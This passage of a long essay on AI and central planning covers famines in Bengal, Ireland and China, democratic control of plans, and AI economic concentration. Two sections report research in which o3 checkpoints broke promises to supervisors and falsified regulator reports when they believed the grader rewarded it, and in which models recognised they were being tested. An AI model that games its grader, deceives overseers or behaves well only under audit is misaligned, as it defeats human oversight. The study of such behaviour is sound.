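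Dai also pointed out that merged monopolies can charge each other fair internal prices. Suppose a steel monopoly makes steel for 2 a unit and sells it to a car monopoly, which needs one unit per car and has no other costs. The number of cars customers buy is 10 minus the price. The steel company makes the most profit by charging 6, and the car company then charges 8 and sells 2 cars, for a combined profit of 12. A merged company would treat steel as costing 2, charge 6 for a car, sell 4 and make 16. Customers and owners both gain, but a merger alone doesn't make the owner sell at cost. A planner that did would sell 8 cars at 2 each.

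If AI removes most of the disadvantages of size, Dai saw no reason why an economy wouldn't be most productive with copies of one AI controlling everything. Some countries might then nationalise all their productive resources and place them under a single AI, perhaps one that served a supreme leader, and other countries would have to do the same or fall behind.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument about companies "quite compelling" if developers could build AI that reliably did what its operators wanted, but he doubted that the political conclusion followed. Competition law already stops many mergers that companies want, and he saw no strong reason for that to end. Dai answered that countries have such laws partly because huge companies are inefficient, and that this reason would disappear. But Dai accepted that some support for these laws comes from people who fear concentrated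 power and would continue to fear it.

Shah was less worried about a powerful government if voters could still control it. He saw more risk in a government that gained power while the people lost control of it, for instance because AI propaganda was so good that the government always won elections.

He also questioned what would force countries to copy one another, since a wasteful company goes bankrupt but a country with a less productive economy doesn't vanish. Dai replied that countries would still compete for power and prestige, and that those that fell behind would have little say in the long-run future. As an example, Dai said that many people in the West wanted to adopt planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West. Dai admitted that the example also counts against the argument, because those people were trusting a theory that turned out to be wrong. Shah agreed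 that military competition would create the pressure Dai described.

I think Shah is right that this outcome isn't automatic in peacetime. In an arms race, though, a government that believes its survival depends on output may not wait for its voters to agree.

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) disputes the idea that the centralised country would win. He argues that central direction works well for copying known technologies but badly for inventing new ones. Soviet officials built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and ran it from the ministries, but the Soviet Union still missed the computer revolution. Japan's closely coordinated car industry was 17 per cent more productive per worker than America's in 1980, but Japan then fell behind in software. If the same holds for AI, Dai's single controller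 would lead for a while and then stall. Frey also doubted that AI could explore the unknown by itself, but he relied partly on poor results in reasoning tests that newer models have largely mastered. His historical argument is stronger, although all the planners in it were human and no country has yet tried what Dai predicted.

### Could such a government last?

Past totalitarian governments, which tried to control nearly all of life, were fairly short-lived. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarises his explanation. Hitler lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China relaxed their control after Stalin and Mao died and less brutal successors took over. The main threat to such a regime is therefore its next leader. Future leaders must also see enough of the outside world to keep up with rivals, and what they see may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan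 concluded that the greatest risks of lasting totalitarianism came from any technology that solved the succession problem and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no outside world to compare with.

His own example of such a technology was genetic testing. Econlib quotes him suggesting that a regime might use it to defend itself instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. But AI also fits the argument well. A planning system doesn't grow old, and its controllers can copy its objective function exactly from one version to the next, so it would have no equivalent of the successors who dismantled Stalin's and Mao's policies. If the planned economy also worked well enough to prevent shortages, future leaders would no longer look abroad and see that everyone else was richer, which was one of the pressures that ended Soviet rule.

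A government would still find it hard to last a very long time. One with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for 1,000 years. To have an even chance, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent and keep it there through wars, disasters and quarrels among its leaders. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that no past regime has come close to the dominance this would take.

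Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). He called the estimate guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over it. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could be used to justify the world government he feared.

More recent writers worry that a lead in AI could reinforce itself. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a country or company ahead in AI could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by shaping international regulation while it was still ahead. 80,000 Hours thinks that wealth, control of institutions and control of information could each make the others easier to get. It also lists factors that could limit this concentration of power. Competitors might catch up quickly,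 good models might stay widely available, and AI might make it easier for governments to consult citizens directly. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant asked how any such system could outlast a hundred generations. Another answered that surveillance or genetic engineering might make revolt almost impossible. That answer relied on technology being unpredictable, which is just as much a reason to expect regimes to fall.

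Better surveillance could make theft by a ruler more expensive to prevent, even if it didn't guarantee the ruler's survival in office. In the extended version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, if surveillance raised a ruler's yearly chance of staying in office after a theft from 90 to 99 per cent, the payment needed to prevent the theft would rise from 53 to 92 out of 100.

### Whom does the planning system obey?

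All of this assumes the system does what its controllers want. A solver like the one in the village kitchen has no aims of its own and only maximises the formula somebody typed in. Modern AI models are different because developers train them instead of writing out their goals. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. During training, the two can look the same.

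*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run, made two copies of each, and trained both copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

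| How often the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, gave similar results. On harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on.

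This run had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The increase was also small or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. But the researchers expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because meeting the grader's criteria earns a high score in almost any task.

The worry is that a planning AI might serve whoever scores its plans. Suppose the law requires it to keep everyone fed, but the ministry that trains it scores its plans by reported industrial output. An AI like the late version of o3 might learn to favour output even when it knew what the law required. A ruler who controlled the scoring could then redirect the economy without changing the constitution. If nobody controlled the scoring well, the AI might learn to produce reports that looked good, as Soviet managers did.

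A planning authority could reduce the risk by leaving the main calculation to an ordinary solver and using trained models only for smaller jobs, such as reading factory reports. Someone would still choose the solver's formula, but people could read it.

### Audits and bribes

Defenders of algorithmic planning can argue that software is easier to hold to account than officials, whose decisions can't be rerun. Lazarev and Gregory needed archives that had stayed closed for decades to learn how Stalin's commission gave out cars. An auditor with access to a rationing program could take 1,000 people's records, change only their party membership, run the program again, and see within minutes whose rations changed.

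Auditing works well for solvers and fixed formulas, provided that the authorities give auditors access. It is less reliable for trained models. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded will pass an audit and may behave differently afterwards. Secret loyalties would be even harder to find if the developer had much better AI than the auditors.

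Software also can't take bribes. The officials in Shleifer and Vishny's model hold goods back to collect bribes, but a program instructed to supply ten units would supply ten. Some of the corruption would move to the people who enter the data or set the weights, but there would be fewer of them, and the program could record every change they made.

However, if officials can't be bribed, people can't pay them to ignore trading, as many North Koreans did to survive. A reader of Dai's post quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that an AI system has no unhappy staff for rivals to hire away or pay for secrets. Bostrom was describing an advantage over organisations run by people, but it would also help a government hide a famine.

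### What rulers would fail to see

The most hopeful argument is that algorithms would worsen dictators' judgment. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) compare political systems to machines that use feedback to correct themselves. Democracies get this feedback from elections, courts and newspapers. Autocracies silence these sources, so their rulers have trouble learning whether a policy works, and an algorithm trained on the remaining data will reproduce the rulers' prejudices. For example, if police use arrest records to predict who is disloyal, the program will direct them to the groups they already suspected, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

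In their Chinese examples, officials undermined systems meant to inform the central government. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online network for reporting diseases, but when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities punished a doctor who warned about it. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city flats to improve the statistics, and the villagers became poor again.

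In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a co-author of the essay admitted that its arguments were "plausibility claims" and recommended research by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had tested a similar idea by studying AI censorship with Chinese data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, because frightened people stop writing the things it needs to learn from. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* now calls this the "authoritarian data problem". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and code words to get past the censors, but suggests that governments could get around the data shortage by training the AI on posts from freer platforms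 abroad.

Even with good data, rulers must choose between flagging many innocent people and missing many plotters. In a city of a million people where 100 are planning a revolt, a program that flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will pick out 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. A higher threshold for flagging people might wrongly flag only 1,000 but miss half the plotters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes Chinese policy swinging between the two, tightening control until the false alarms cause anger and then abruptly loosening it.

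These limits apply most to what people think, which they can hide. They apply less to what people eat or how much electricity a factory uses, which a planner can measure without asking anyone's opinion. So a planner might run the economy competently for years without detecting the anger that leads to an uprising.

Misinformed rulers are dangerous too. Stalin suspected hungry peasants of hiding grain and sent officials to search for it. If his successors had trained a program on the records of those searches, it would have marked the same villages as suspicious, and the next officials would have had a risk score to justify taking the food.

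## Do market economies cause the same harm in other ways?

Between 1.5 and 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although Bengal, then a province of British India, had no central plan. Farmers sold rice to merchants, merchants sold it to whoever could pay, and people without land lived on what they earned. Like Stalin's officials, the provincial government searched hungry villages for hidden grain, sending out about 30,000 temporary workers in June 1943, but they found very little. If markets can also cause famine, the case against planning has to be that plans do it more often, on a larger scale, or in ways that are harder to stop.

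### Wants backed by money

Sellers respond to effective demand, which means wants backed by money. A person with no money may need bread more than anyone else, but the baker has no reason to bake for them. Shalizi writes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that a market lets people make their needs known only "up to a limit set by how much money they have". He thinks this is as much a choice of values as the formula in a planning program, and an ugly one, because it puts the whims of the rich ahead of the needs of the poor.

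A market can leave region B hungry without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose employers in regions A and B buy the 100 tonnes of grain at auction to feed their workers, and each unit of output sells for 1. A tonne earns 3 in region A and 2 in region B, so A's employers can always outbid B's. They buy the 80 tonnes they can use, and B's employers get the other 20 for 2 a tonne, which is also the shadow price that the planning program gave. Each region gets the same amount of grain as under the plan.

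The remedy is similar too. If the government gave people in B 40 units of money, they could pay 3 a tonne for the 40 tonnes they need, and A's employers would gain nothing by bidding higher. A would get 60 tonnes and total output would be 260, just as under the plan with a guaranteed ration. Shalizi blames gross inequality for this kind of hunger, not exchange. He would like to combine markets with roughly equal incomes, but doubts that this is politically possible.

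Defenders of markets rightly reply that high prices, unlike rations, attract traders from elsewhere and give farmers a reason to plant more. But hungry people can push the price up only if they have money. According to Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Adam Smith's argument for free trade in grain was about meeting market demand efficiently, and it doesn't apply to needs that people can't pay for. British officials in India often missed this distinction. In 1812 the governor of Bombay cited Smith when he refused to move food into a famine area in Gujarat. During the Orissa famine of 1865 and 1866, a local commissioner was disappointed that private traders hadn't responded to the urgent need for grain.

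### How people lose their claim to food

Sen's theory of famine starts from the observation that people can starve when there is plenty of food if they can't get hold of it. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) explains the theory. Everyone has an endowment, which includes land, tools, skills, the ability to work and, in some countries, citizenship of a state that pays benefits. By producing, trading or claiming benefits, people can turn their endowment into various combinations of goods. If no combination includes enough food, they will starve unless somebody helps them. Charity doesn't count as an entitlement, because nobody has a legal right to it.

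A fisherman can lose his entitlement to food if his boat sinks or he catches too few fish. He can also starve while catching as many fish as ever, if the price of fish falls far enough against the price of rice. Sen wrote that starvation deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance". In this case nobody has stolen from the fisherman or broken a contract, and the merchant who won't give him rice is within the law.

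### Bengal in 1943

The war had already strained Bengal's food supply. Japan's conquest of Burma cut off rice imports in 1942, and a cyclone, floods and a fungus damaged the winter harvest. Along much of the coast, the authorities also removed boats that could carry more than ten people so that Japanese troops couldn't use them, and many fishermen lost their living. Heavy military spending, which the government funded partly by printing money, drove up prices. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost 13 to 14 rupees in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August.

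Village wages didn't keep up with the price of rice. Sen found records from a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district showing that a day's pay for an unskilled man bought about 2.5 kilograms of rice in December 1941 but only about 600 grams by May 1943, and this usually had to feed a family. Barbers did even worse, since the price of a haircut came to buy less than a fifth as much rice as before. Sharecroppers were often just as poor as labourers in normal times, but they took their pay in rice, so higher prices hurt them much less. A survey of 386 villages found large differences between occupations in how many families became destitute.

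| Family's occupation in January 1943 | Destitute by May 1944 |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Farming their own land or sharecropping | 1.3% |

Bengal was not a pure market economy, though. Calcutta's factories supplied the war, and officials and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers there and to their families. From March 1943 the government also bought rice in the countryside at market prices, and rural prices rose sharply. By July starving villagers filled the streets of Calcutta, while the city's workers had enough to eat. The Soviet state had also fed industrial workers first, but Bengal's government could do so simply by paying more for rice than villagers could afford.

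### Was there enough rice?

Sen calculated that Bengal had about 5 per cent less rice in 1943 than its average for the previous five years, but 13 per cent more than in 1941, when there was no famine. After allowing for wheat imports and population growth, he found about 9 per cent more grain per person in 1943 than in 1941. He blamed the famine on a collapse in what poor people could buy, which panic and speculation made worse as farmers and traders held back stocks.

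The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) thinks the shortage was real. In *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, he points out that officials looked hard for the missing rice and failed to find it. Searches in the districts found about 100,000 tons in large stores, roughly 1 per cent of a year's supply, and a search of Calcutta was no more successful. Of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, only 43 concerned rice. Prices dropped steeply after the excellent harvest that winter, but Ó Gráda thinks they would have fallen further if speculators had been holding large stocks that they now had to sell. In early 1944 rice still cost roughly as much in real terms as it had two years earlier. Small farmers also sold huge amounts of land in 1943 to buy food, which they would hardly have done if they had rice stored.

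Sen's figures came from official crop statistics. Ó Gráda (2007) reports in *The Ripple that Drowns?* that John Woodhead, who chaired the government's inquiry into the famine, later admitted to "relying on quite unreliable data". Bowbrick, a more hostile critic, argues in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines* that Sen's account is arithmetically impossible, because the rest of the population couldn't have eaten that much extra food. By a rough calculation, if total supply had been normal and a third of Bengal had lost half its food, everyone else would have had to eat a quarter more than usual, or somebody would have had to store the difference.

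The evidence favours a real shortage of unknown size, but Sen's theory still explains why a barber was much more likely to starve than a sharecropper, and why the authorities were so slow to react. The government in Delhi estimated the shortfall in rice and millet at about 1 per cent of the country's grain crop, which seemed manageable, so it paid little attention to what had happened to village wages. A planner who watched only total output could make the same mistake.

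Economists who trust markets can fairly object that traders weren't free to move grain, because Indian provinces had banned exports to one another. In early June 1943 a maund of rice cost about 30 rupees in one Bengal town, 13 rupees in Bareilly in northern India and 6 rupees in Larkana, in what is now Pakistan. With open borders, merchants would have had a strong incentive to send rice to Bengal, although some of it would still have gone to those who could pay most. The war cabinet in London also refused to release enough ships to import grain, and Ó Gráda blames the famine mainly on this refusal to divert food and shipping from the war. If he is right, a government's decision was as much to blame in Bengal as in the Soviet Union, but in Bengal the market largely determined which people died.

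### Ireland and other famines under markets

From 1845 onwards, a potato disease destroyed the main food of Ireland's poor, and about a million of the country's more than eight million people died. Merchants kept shipping food to England, and Sen saw nothing strange in this, because customers there could pay for it. The exports don't explain the whole disaster, since Ireland imported far more grain than it exported in 1847, but by then many labourers had no income to buy any of it.

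Ó Gráda puts the excess death rate in the Irish famine at 120 per 1,000 people. China's famine under Mao killed between about 25 and 70 per 1,000, depending on the estimate of total deaths, and Bengal's killed about 35. A poor country with no effective relief can therefore lose a larger share of its people under a market economy than under a central plan. Ireland's dependence on a single crop made it unusually vulnerable, but it was also governed by the richest industrial state of the time.

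*The Origins of the Third World*, a Corner House briefing, describes a similar pattern in the late nineteenth-century famines in India and China. Droughts ruined the crops, but there were almost always surpluses elsewhere in the country or empire. Commodity markets and speculation kept the grain out of reach of the hungry, and governments did little to help. Far fewer people had died in comparable droughts two centuries earlier, which the briefing attributes to better state policies. Those earlier states had no central plan, so a government doesn't need to control the whole economy to prevent a famine.

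### Deaths that make no news

Famines are easier to notice than ordinary poverty. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Dreze and Sen compared India, which had avoided a major famine since independence, with China, which had not. By the mid-1980s, 12 out of every 1,000 people in India died each year, compared with 7 out of every 1,000 in China. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its famine, for which the book uses an estimate of just under 30 million.

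The linguist Noam Chomsky later used these figures to argue that capitalism in democratic India had killed more people than communism had anywhere, but they don't support this. India also had five-year plans, state-owned steel mills and banks, and licences for private factories, so it was hardly a free market. China's low death rate owed a lot to village health workers, schools and basic rations, which other kinds of government can also provide. The Indian state of Kerala reached a life expectancy close to China's under elected governments and without a famine.

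The comparison is still a fair warning against judging an economy only by its famines. Children's deaths from dirty water and poor food matter as much as deaths from famine, and a country can lose millions of people this way over decades without anyone having to resign.

### Do democracies have famines?

Sen thought that India had avoided famine because opposition parties and newspapers would have attacked the government if it had allowed one. He later claimed that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. China's leaders in 1959 had no such critics. But the same pressure did much less to reduce everyday hunger in India, because newspapers report starvation, if only briefly, but rarely report chronic malnutrition.

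There is good evidence that the pressure matters. Ó Gráda cites a study by the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian states with more newspaper readers and more accountable politicians provided more generous disaster relief. The Bengal famine of 1943 is also consistent with this. Wartime censors suppressed details of the October 1942 cyclone until January 1943, and the famine became world news only after *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper that had praised the government's efforts for months, began printing photographs of it in August 1943.

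Critics of Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines point to Bangladesh, which elected a government in 1973 and had a famine in 1974. The political scientist Olivier Rubin adds the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can answer that Bangladesh's democracy was already breaking down and, as Ó Gráda also thinks, that Malawi and Niger had very few excess deaths. But the claim becomes impossible to disprove if any democracy that has a famine stops counting as a functioning one. It is safer to say that elections and a free press make a large famine much less likely.

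That is an argument for political freedom, though, and only partly for markets. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government employed nearly five million people at the peak on public works such as roads and dams. Because these workers now had wages to spend, private traders brought in grain to sell to them.

### Health at equal income

The best-known statistical case for planned economies concerns ordinary health. *Economic Development, Political-Economic System, and the Physical Quality of Life* (Cereseto and Waitzkin, 1986) uses mainly World Bank data on 123 countries to compare socialist and capitalist countries at similar income levels on infant deaths, life expectancy, literacy, numbers of doctors and other measures. The socialist countries did better in 28 of 30 comparisons.

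Much of the data came from the governments being assessed. The Soviet Union stopped publishing its infant death rate in the mid-1970s, when it was rising, and its hospitals didn't count many very premature babies who died in their first week. Cereseto and Waitzkin also put countries with recent revolutions in a separate group, which left several poor and war-torn socialist states out of the main comparison. Their data, from around 1980, also don't include the people who starved twenty years earlier.

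The more serious objection is that comparing countries at equal income hides any harm central planning does by making a country poorer. North Korea, for instance, would be compared with poor capitalist countries instead of South Korea, which started out in a similar position in 1945. The study is therefore better evidence about how governments used the income they had than about which system people should want to live under.

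The result is believable on that narrower point, because planned economies did tend to provide vaccinations, clinics and schools to people who couldn't have paid for them. Leaving the system could also be deadly. Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, as jobs and public services collapsed. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee linked rapid mass privatisation in former communist countries to a rise of about 13 per cent in deaths among working-age men. Other researchers have disputed the link, partly because heavy drinking and earlier Soviet anti-alcohol policies also explain some of the pattern.

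### Planners inside the market

Market economies also contain a great deal of planning. Shalizi retells a thought experiment by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks at Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture would be green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations where a boss tells them what to do.

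Large companies now plan on a scale that Soviet officials couldn't have managed. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that Walmart and Amazon are planned economies internally, and that the Soviet Union failed for lack of computing power. The blog post *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) takes up their argument and adds that such companies, when unrestrained, treat their workers about as badly as Soviet factory managers did. The comparison has limits, since market prices and rivals still keep Walmart's plans in check.

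Profit gives these firms a clear goal, but Shalizi also calls it blinkered. Anything that doesn't affect profit is left out of the plan, as region B's hunger was. In 2019 *The Verge* reported on documents showing that one Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people in roughly a year for working too slowly. Software tracked each worker's speed and could generate warnings and dismissals by itself, although Amazon said managers could overrule it.

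A dismissed warehouse worker can look for another employer, and Amazon doesn't control their home or their food. This protection depends on having somewhere else to go. In the 1890s the Pullman company, which built railway carriages, owned the town near Chicago where many of its workers lived. When orders fell, it cut wages sharply but kept rents the same. The workers went on strike in 1894, and federal troops helped to break the strike. Pullman had come close to the power that Hayek feared in a state, but a court could still take that power away. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town's houses.

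### One source of answers

AI could put more of the market inside companies like these. In a column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu argued that this challenges Hayek more deeply than AI socialism does. Hayek assumed that markets keep knowledge and decisions spread out, but large language models may by their nature require a lot of centralisation. Acemoglu finds it easy to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one of them. Control of data already makes it hard for new companies to compete. It also supports businesses that sell advertising by keeping people online, and he blames these businesses for spreading outrage and extremism. He therefore favours regulation.

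Acemoglu accepts that Google or Microsoft controlling information is different from the Chinese Communist Party controlling it, but he thinks that even centralisation that looks harmless does economic and political harm. If most people ask the same few systems which job to take or whom to vote for, the companies that run those systems could have a lot of power over people without owning the farms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whom Hot Air quotes, say that centralised economic power can also weaken incentives to invest in people's skills.

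### When nobody needs the work

Most people in a market economy live by selling their labour. Suppose software can do a bookkeeper's work for £5,000 a year. Employers will then pay a human bookkeeper little more than that. If food and rent cost £12,000, the bookkeeper, like the barbers of Bengal, can no longer earn enough to live on, despite being as skilled and hard-working as before.

Many economists expect a milder outcome. As long as AI capacity is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns the most, which will leave other work for people. Past machines destroyed many trades, yet wages rose in the long run because workers moved to new jobs and goods became cheaper. But even if people can always find some work, it may pay poorly. Workers would be worse off if wages fell faster than the prices of food, housing and energy, and those prices could even rise if AI companies compete with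 households for land and electricity.

Compensating people for wages lost to automation might be cheap. If automation raised an economy's output from 100 units to 300 but cut workers' earnings from 60 units to 30, a tax of about 11 per cent on the other 270 units would restore what workers had lost. But a government would have to pass that tax, and Drago and Laine's worry that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need applies to market economies too. People who own shares or land would gain even without the tax, but the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*.

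### Drift without a planner

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this worry further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed soldiers and taxpayers, and culture needed human writers and audiences. If AI can take over these roles, each replacement may make sense on its own, because a company that insists on slower human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, but each replacement also removes a reason for these institutions to pay attention to what people want.

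The changes could reinforce one another even without a power-seeking AI or a dictator who controls one. Companies that run mostly on AI could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that collect taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters. People who then tried to fix the economy through politics might find that they had lost influence there too. Companies would not have to stop producing for lack of well-paid customers, since they could sell to one another and to their owners.

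One objection is that people would still own the companies and cast the votes, and could have AI advisers to help them organise. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry that competition would punish anyone who used that influence to slow the move away from human labour. That seems more likely between rival countries than within a single democracy with strong laws. Their argument is a forecast, and no economy has yet come close to doing without human labour. But they do identify a danger that central planning doesn't have, which is that people harmed by thousands of separate business decisions may have no one to blame and no single decision to reverse.

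Plans and markets can both leave people with nothing to eat, but they differ in how many people they can harm at once and how easily someone can step in. The table compares a full central plan with a market economy that has little public relief.

| | Full central plan | Market economy |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm | A goal that leaves people out, or a ruler who uses the plan against them | People can't earn enough to buy what they need |
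| Who is answerable | The planner, if anyone is able to challenge it | Often nobody in particular, except a government that fails to help |
| How soon it shows | Late, if the planner also controls the figures and the press | Quickly when prices jump or jobs disappear, but poverty can go unnoticed for decades |
| What corrects it | A change of policy or of ruler | Public relief, new jobs, trade, or moving elsewhere |
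| How many it can reach at once | Everyone who depends on the plan | Usually certain trades or regions, but widespread automation could reach most wage earners |

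## Could the public keep control of the plan?

Under a full central plan, people can stop a harm only by changing the planner's policy or replacing the planner. Advocates of democratic planning think the public could routinely do both through votes, local councils, randomly selected citizens or an AI with a narrow role. Assessing any such design requires knowing who could take it over, and who could refuse its instructions and still have a job, a home and enough to eat.

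### Votes that go round in circles

Suppose a country can afford one large project, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| | Favourite | Next best | Least wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Clinics | Flats | Railways |
| Group 2 | Flats | Railways | Clinics |
| Group 3 | Railways | Clinics | Flats |

Two thirds of voters prefer clinics to flats, two thirds prefer flats to railways, and two thirds prefer railways to clinics. Whichever project the country builds, most voters would have preferred another. If parliament votes first between clinics and flats, then between the winner and railways, railways win. If it starts with flats and railways, clinics win. A chair who knows these preferences can get any of the three projects chosen by setting the order of the votes.

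In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't limited to one voting method. He considered rules that combine people's rankings, whatever they are, into a consistent ranking for society. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too, that society's choice between two options doesn't depend on how people rank any other option, and that no single voter always gets their way. With three or more options, no rule can meet all these conditions.

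Arrow's theorem also applies to elections in market economies, but a plan has to settle by vote, or by order, many questions that a market leaves to separate buyers. Voting can avoid the problem when the question is a single number, such as the share of the nation's work that goes to health. Suppose five voters want 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, and each likes a figure less the further it is from their own. The middle figure, 20, beats any other in a head-to-head vote, and the voter who wants 30 gains nothing by demanding 100. If the planner took the average, that exaggeration would raise the result from 20 to 34 per cent.

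Separate votes on several shares of the budget may not add up to 100 per cent, though. If three voters each want 60 per cent for a different service (health, housing or transport) and 20 per cent for each of the other two, the median vote for every service is 20 per cent. That leaves 40 per cent of the budget for somebody else to allocate.

The public would find it harder to control the plan's details. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* describes citizens voting on a summary of the plan, which officials then have to fill in. For example, two plans could each give health care 12 per cent of the nation's work, even though only one closes village clinics to enlarge a city hospital. Shalizi admits he can't prove that nobody will solve this problem.

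### Hours, phones and lotteries

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell tried to solve these problems in their 1993 book, *Towards a New Socialism*. In a video interview of the same name, Cockshott (2006) recalled that pro-market ideas were spreading in the British Labour Party at the time, and that he and Cottrell thought they could refute those ideas.

Their unit of account is the hour of work. Someone who works 30 hours gets 30 credits, minus tax, and spends them on goods priced roughly by the labour that went into them. The credits expire when spent, so nobody can use them to buy a factory. Shops adjust prices until stocks sell. If a coat takes 10 hours to make, the planners make more when people will pay 12 credits for it and fewer when people will pay only 8. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, says he can't see how exchanging tokens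 for goods differs from a market. He seems right about coats, but the credits do keep factory ownership out of the market.

Under Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal, there would be no parliament or prime minister, and the public would vote directly on how much of national labour goes to broad areas such as health, education and investment. According to excerpts in *Cockshott and Cottrell* (Equality by Lot, 2025), citizens would vote electronically after televised debates, and the state would give everyone a television and a voting phone. Councils of users and workers, picked by lot, would run the railways, water supply and broadcasters, and would not answer to any minister. Cockshott and Cottrell distrust elections, which they think hand power to an elite. They also see little use in a right to recall officials, which Stalin's constitution included. In *Reflections on Economic Democracy* (2005),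 they say that direct democracy and labour-time accounting separate their proposal from the Soviet model.

A council picked by lot is hard for a faction to capture. If 30 per cent of the public supports a faction, its chance of winning a majority on a council of 100 is about one in 100,000. On a council of 10 the chance is about one in 20, so small local councils are easier to capture.

These odds assume that everyone picked agrees to serve. A commenter on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing officials by lottery, puts the usual acceptance rate at 3 to 5 per cent. If a committed tenth of the population accepts 20 per cent of the time and everyone else 2 per cent, just under 4 per cent of people accept overall, and the committed tenth fills slightly more than half of the seats. Organisers can balance a council by age or income, but not by willingness to serve. Compulsory service, as on juries,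 would solve this, and Cockshott and Cottrell expect citizens to be called up at some point in their lives. Other commenters on the blog thought forcing people to take part would do more harm.

The planning office is the easiest part to capture. Shalizi examined Cockshott's 1990 method and found that it adds up the inputs a plan requires but doesn't choose the plan. In the village kitchen, it would calculate that four batches of bread and six of cakes need 14 kilograms of flour and 10 hours of oven time, but not whether four and six are the right numbers or which of two bread recipes to use. Cockshott's later papers do state the full problem, and solvers have improved greatly since Shalizi wrote. But somebody still has to prepare the alternative plans, and a council of amateurs will mostly choose from those the office prepares.

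Refusing would also be difficult, because the public as a whole is the main employer. Cockshott and Cottrell want the majority to be able to override established property rights without legal restraint. They had land and factories in mind, but a majority could use the same power to cut the credits of an unpopular minority.

### Proposals in rounds

Michael Albert, an American activist, and the economist Robin Hahnel propose planning from the bottom up. In *Real Utopias II*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright calls Albert's book *Parecon* one of the more influential arguments that councils of producers and consumers could coordinate even a complex global economy.

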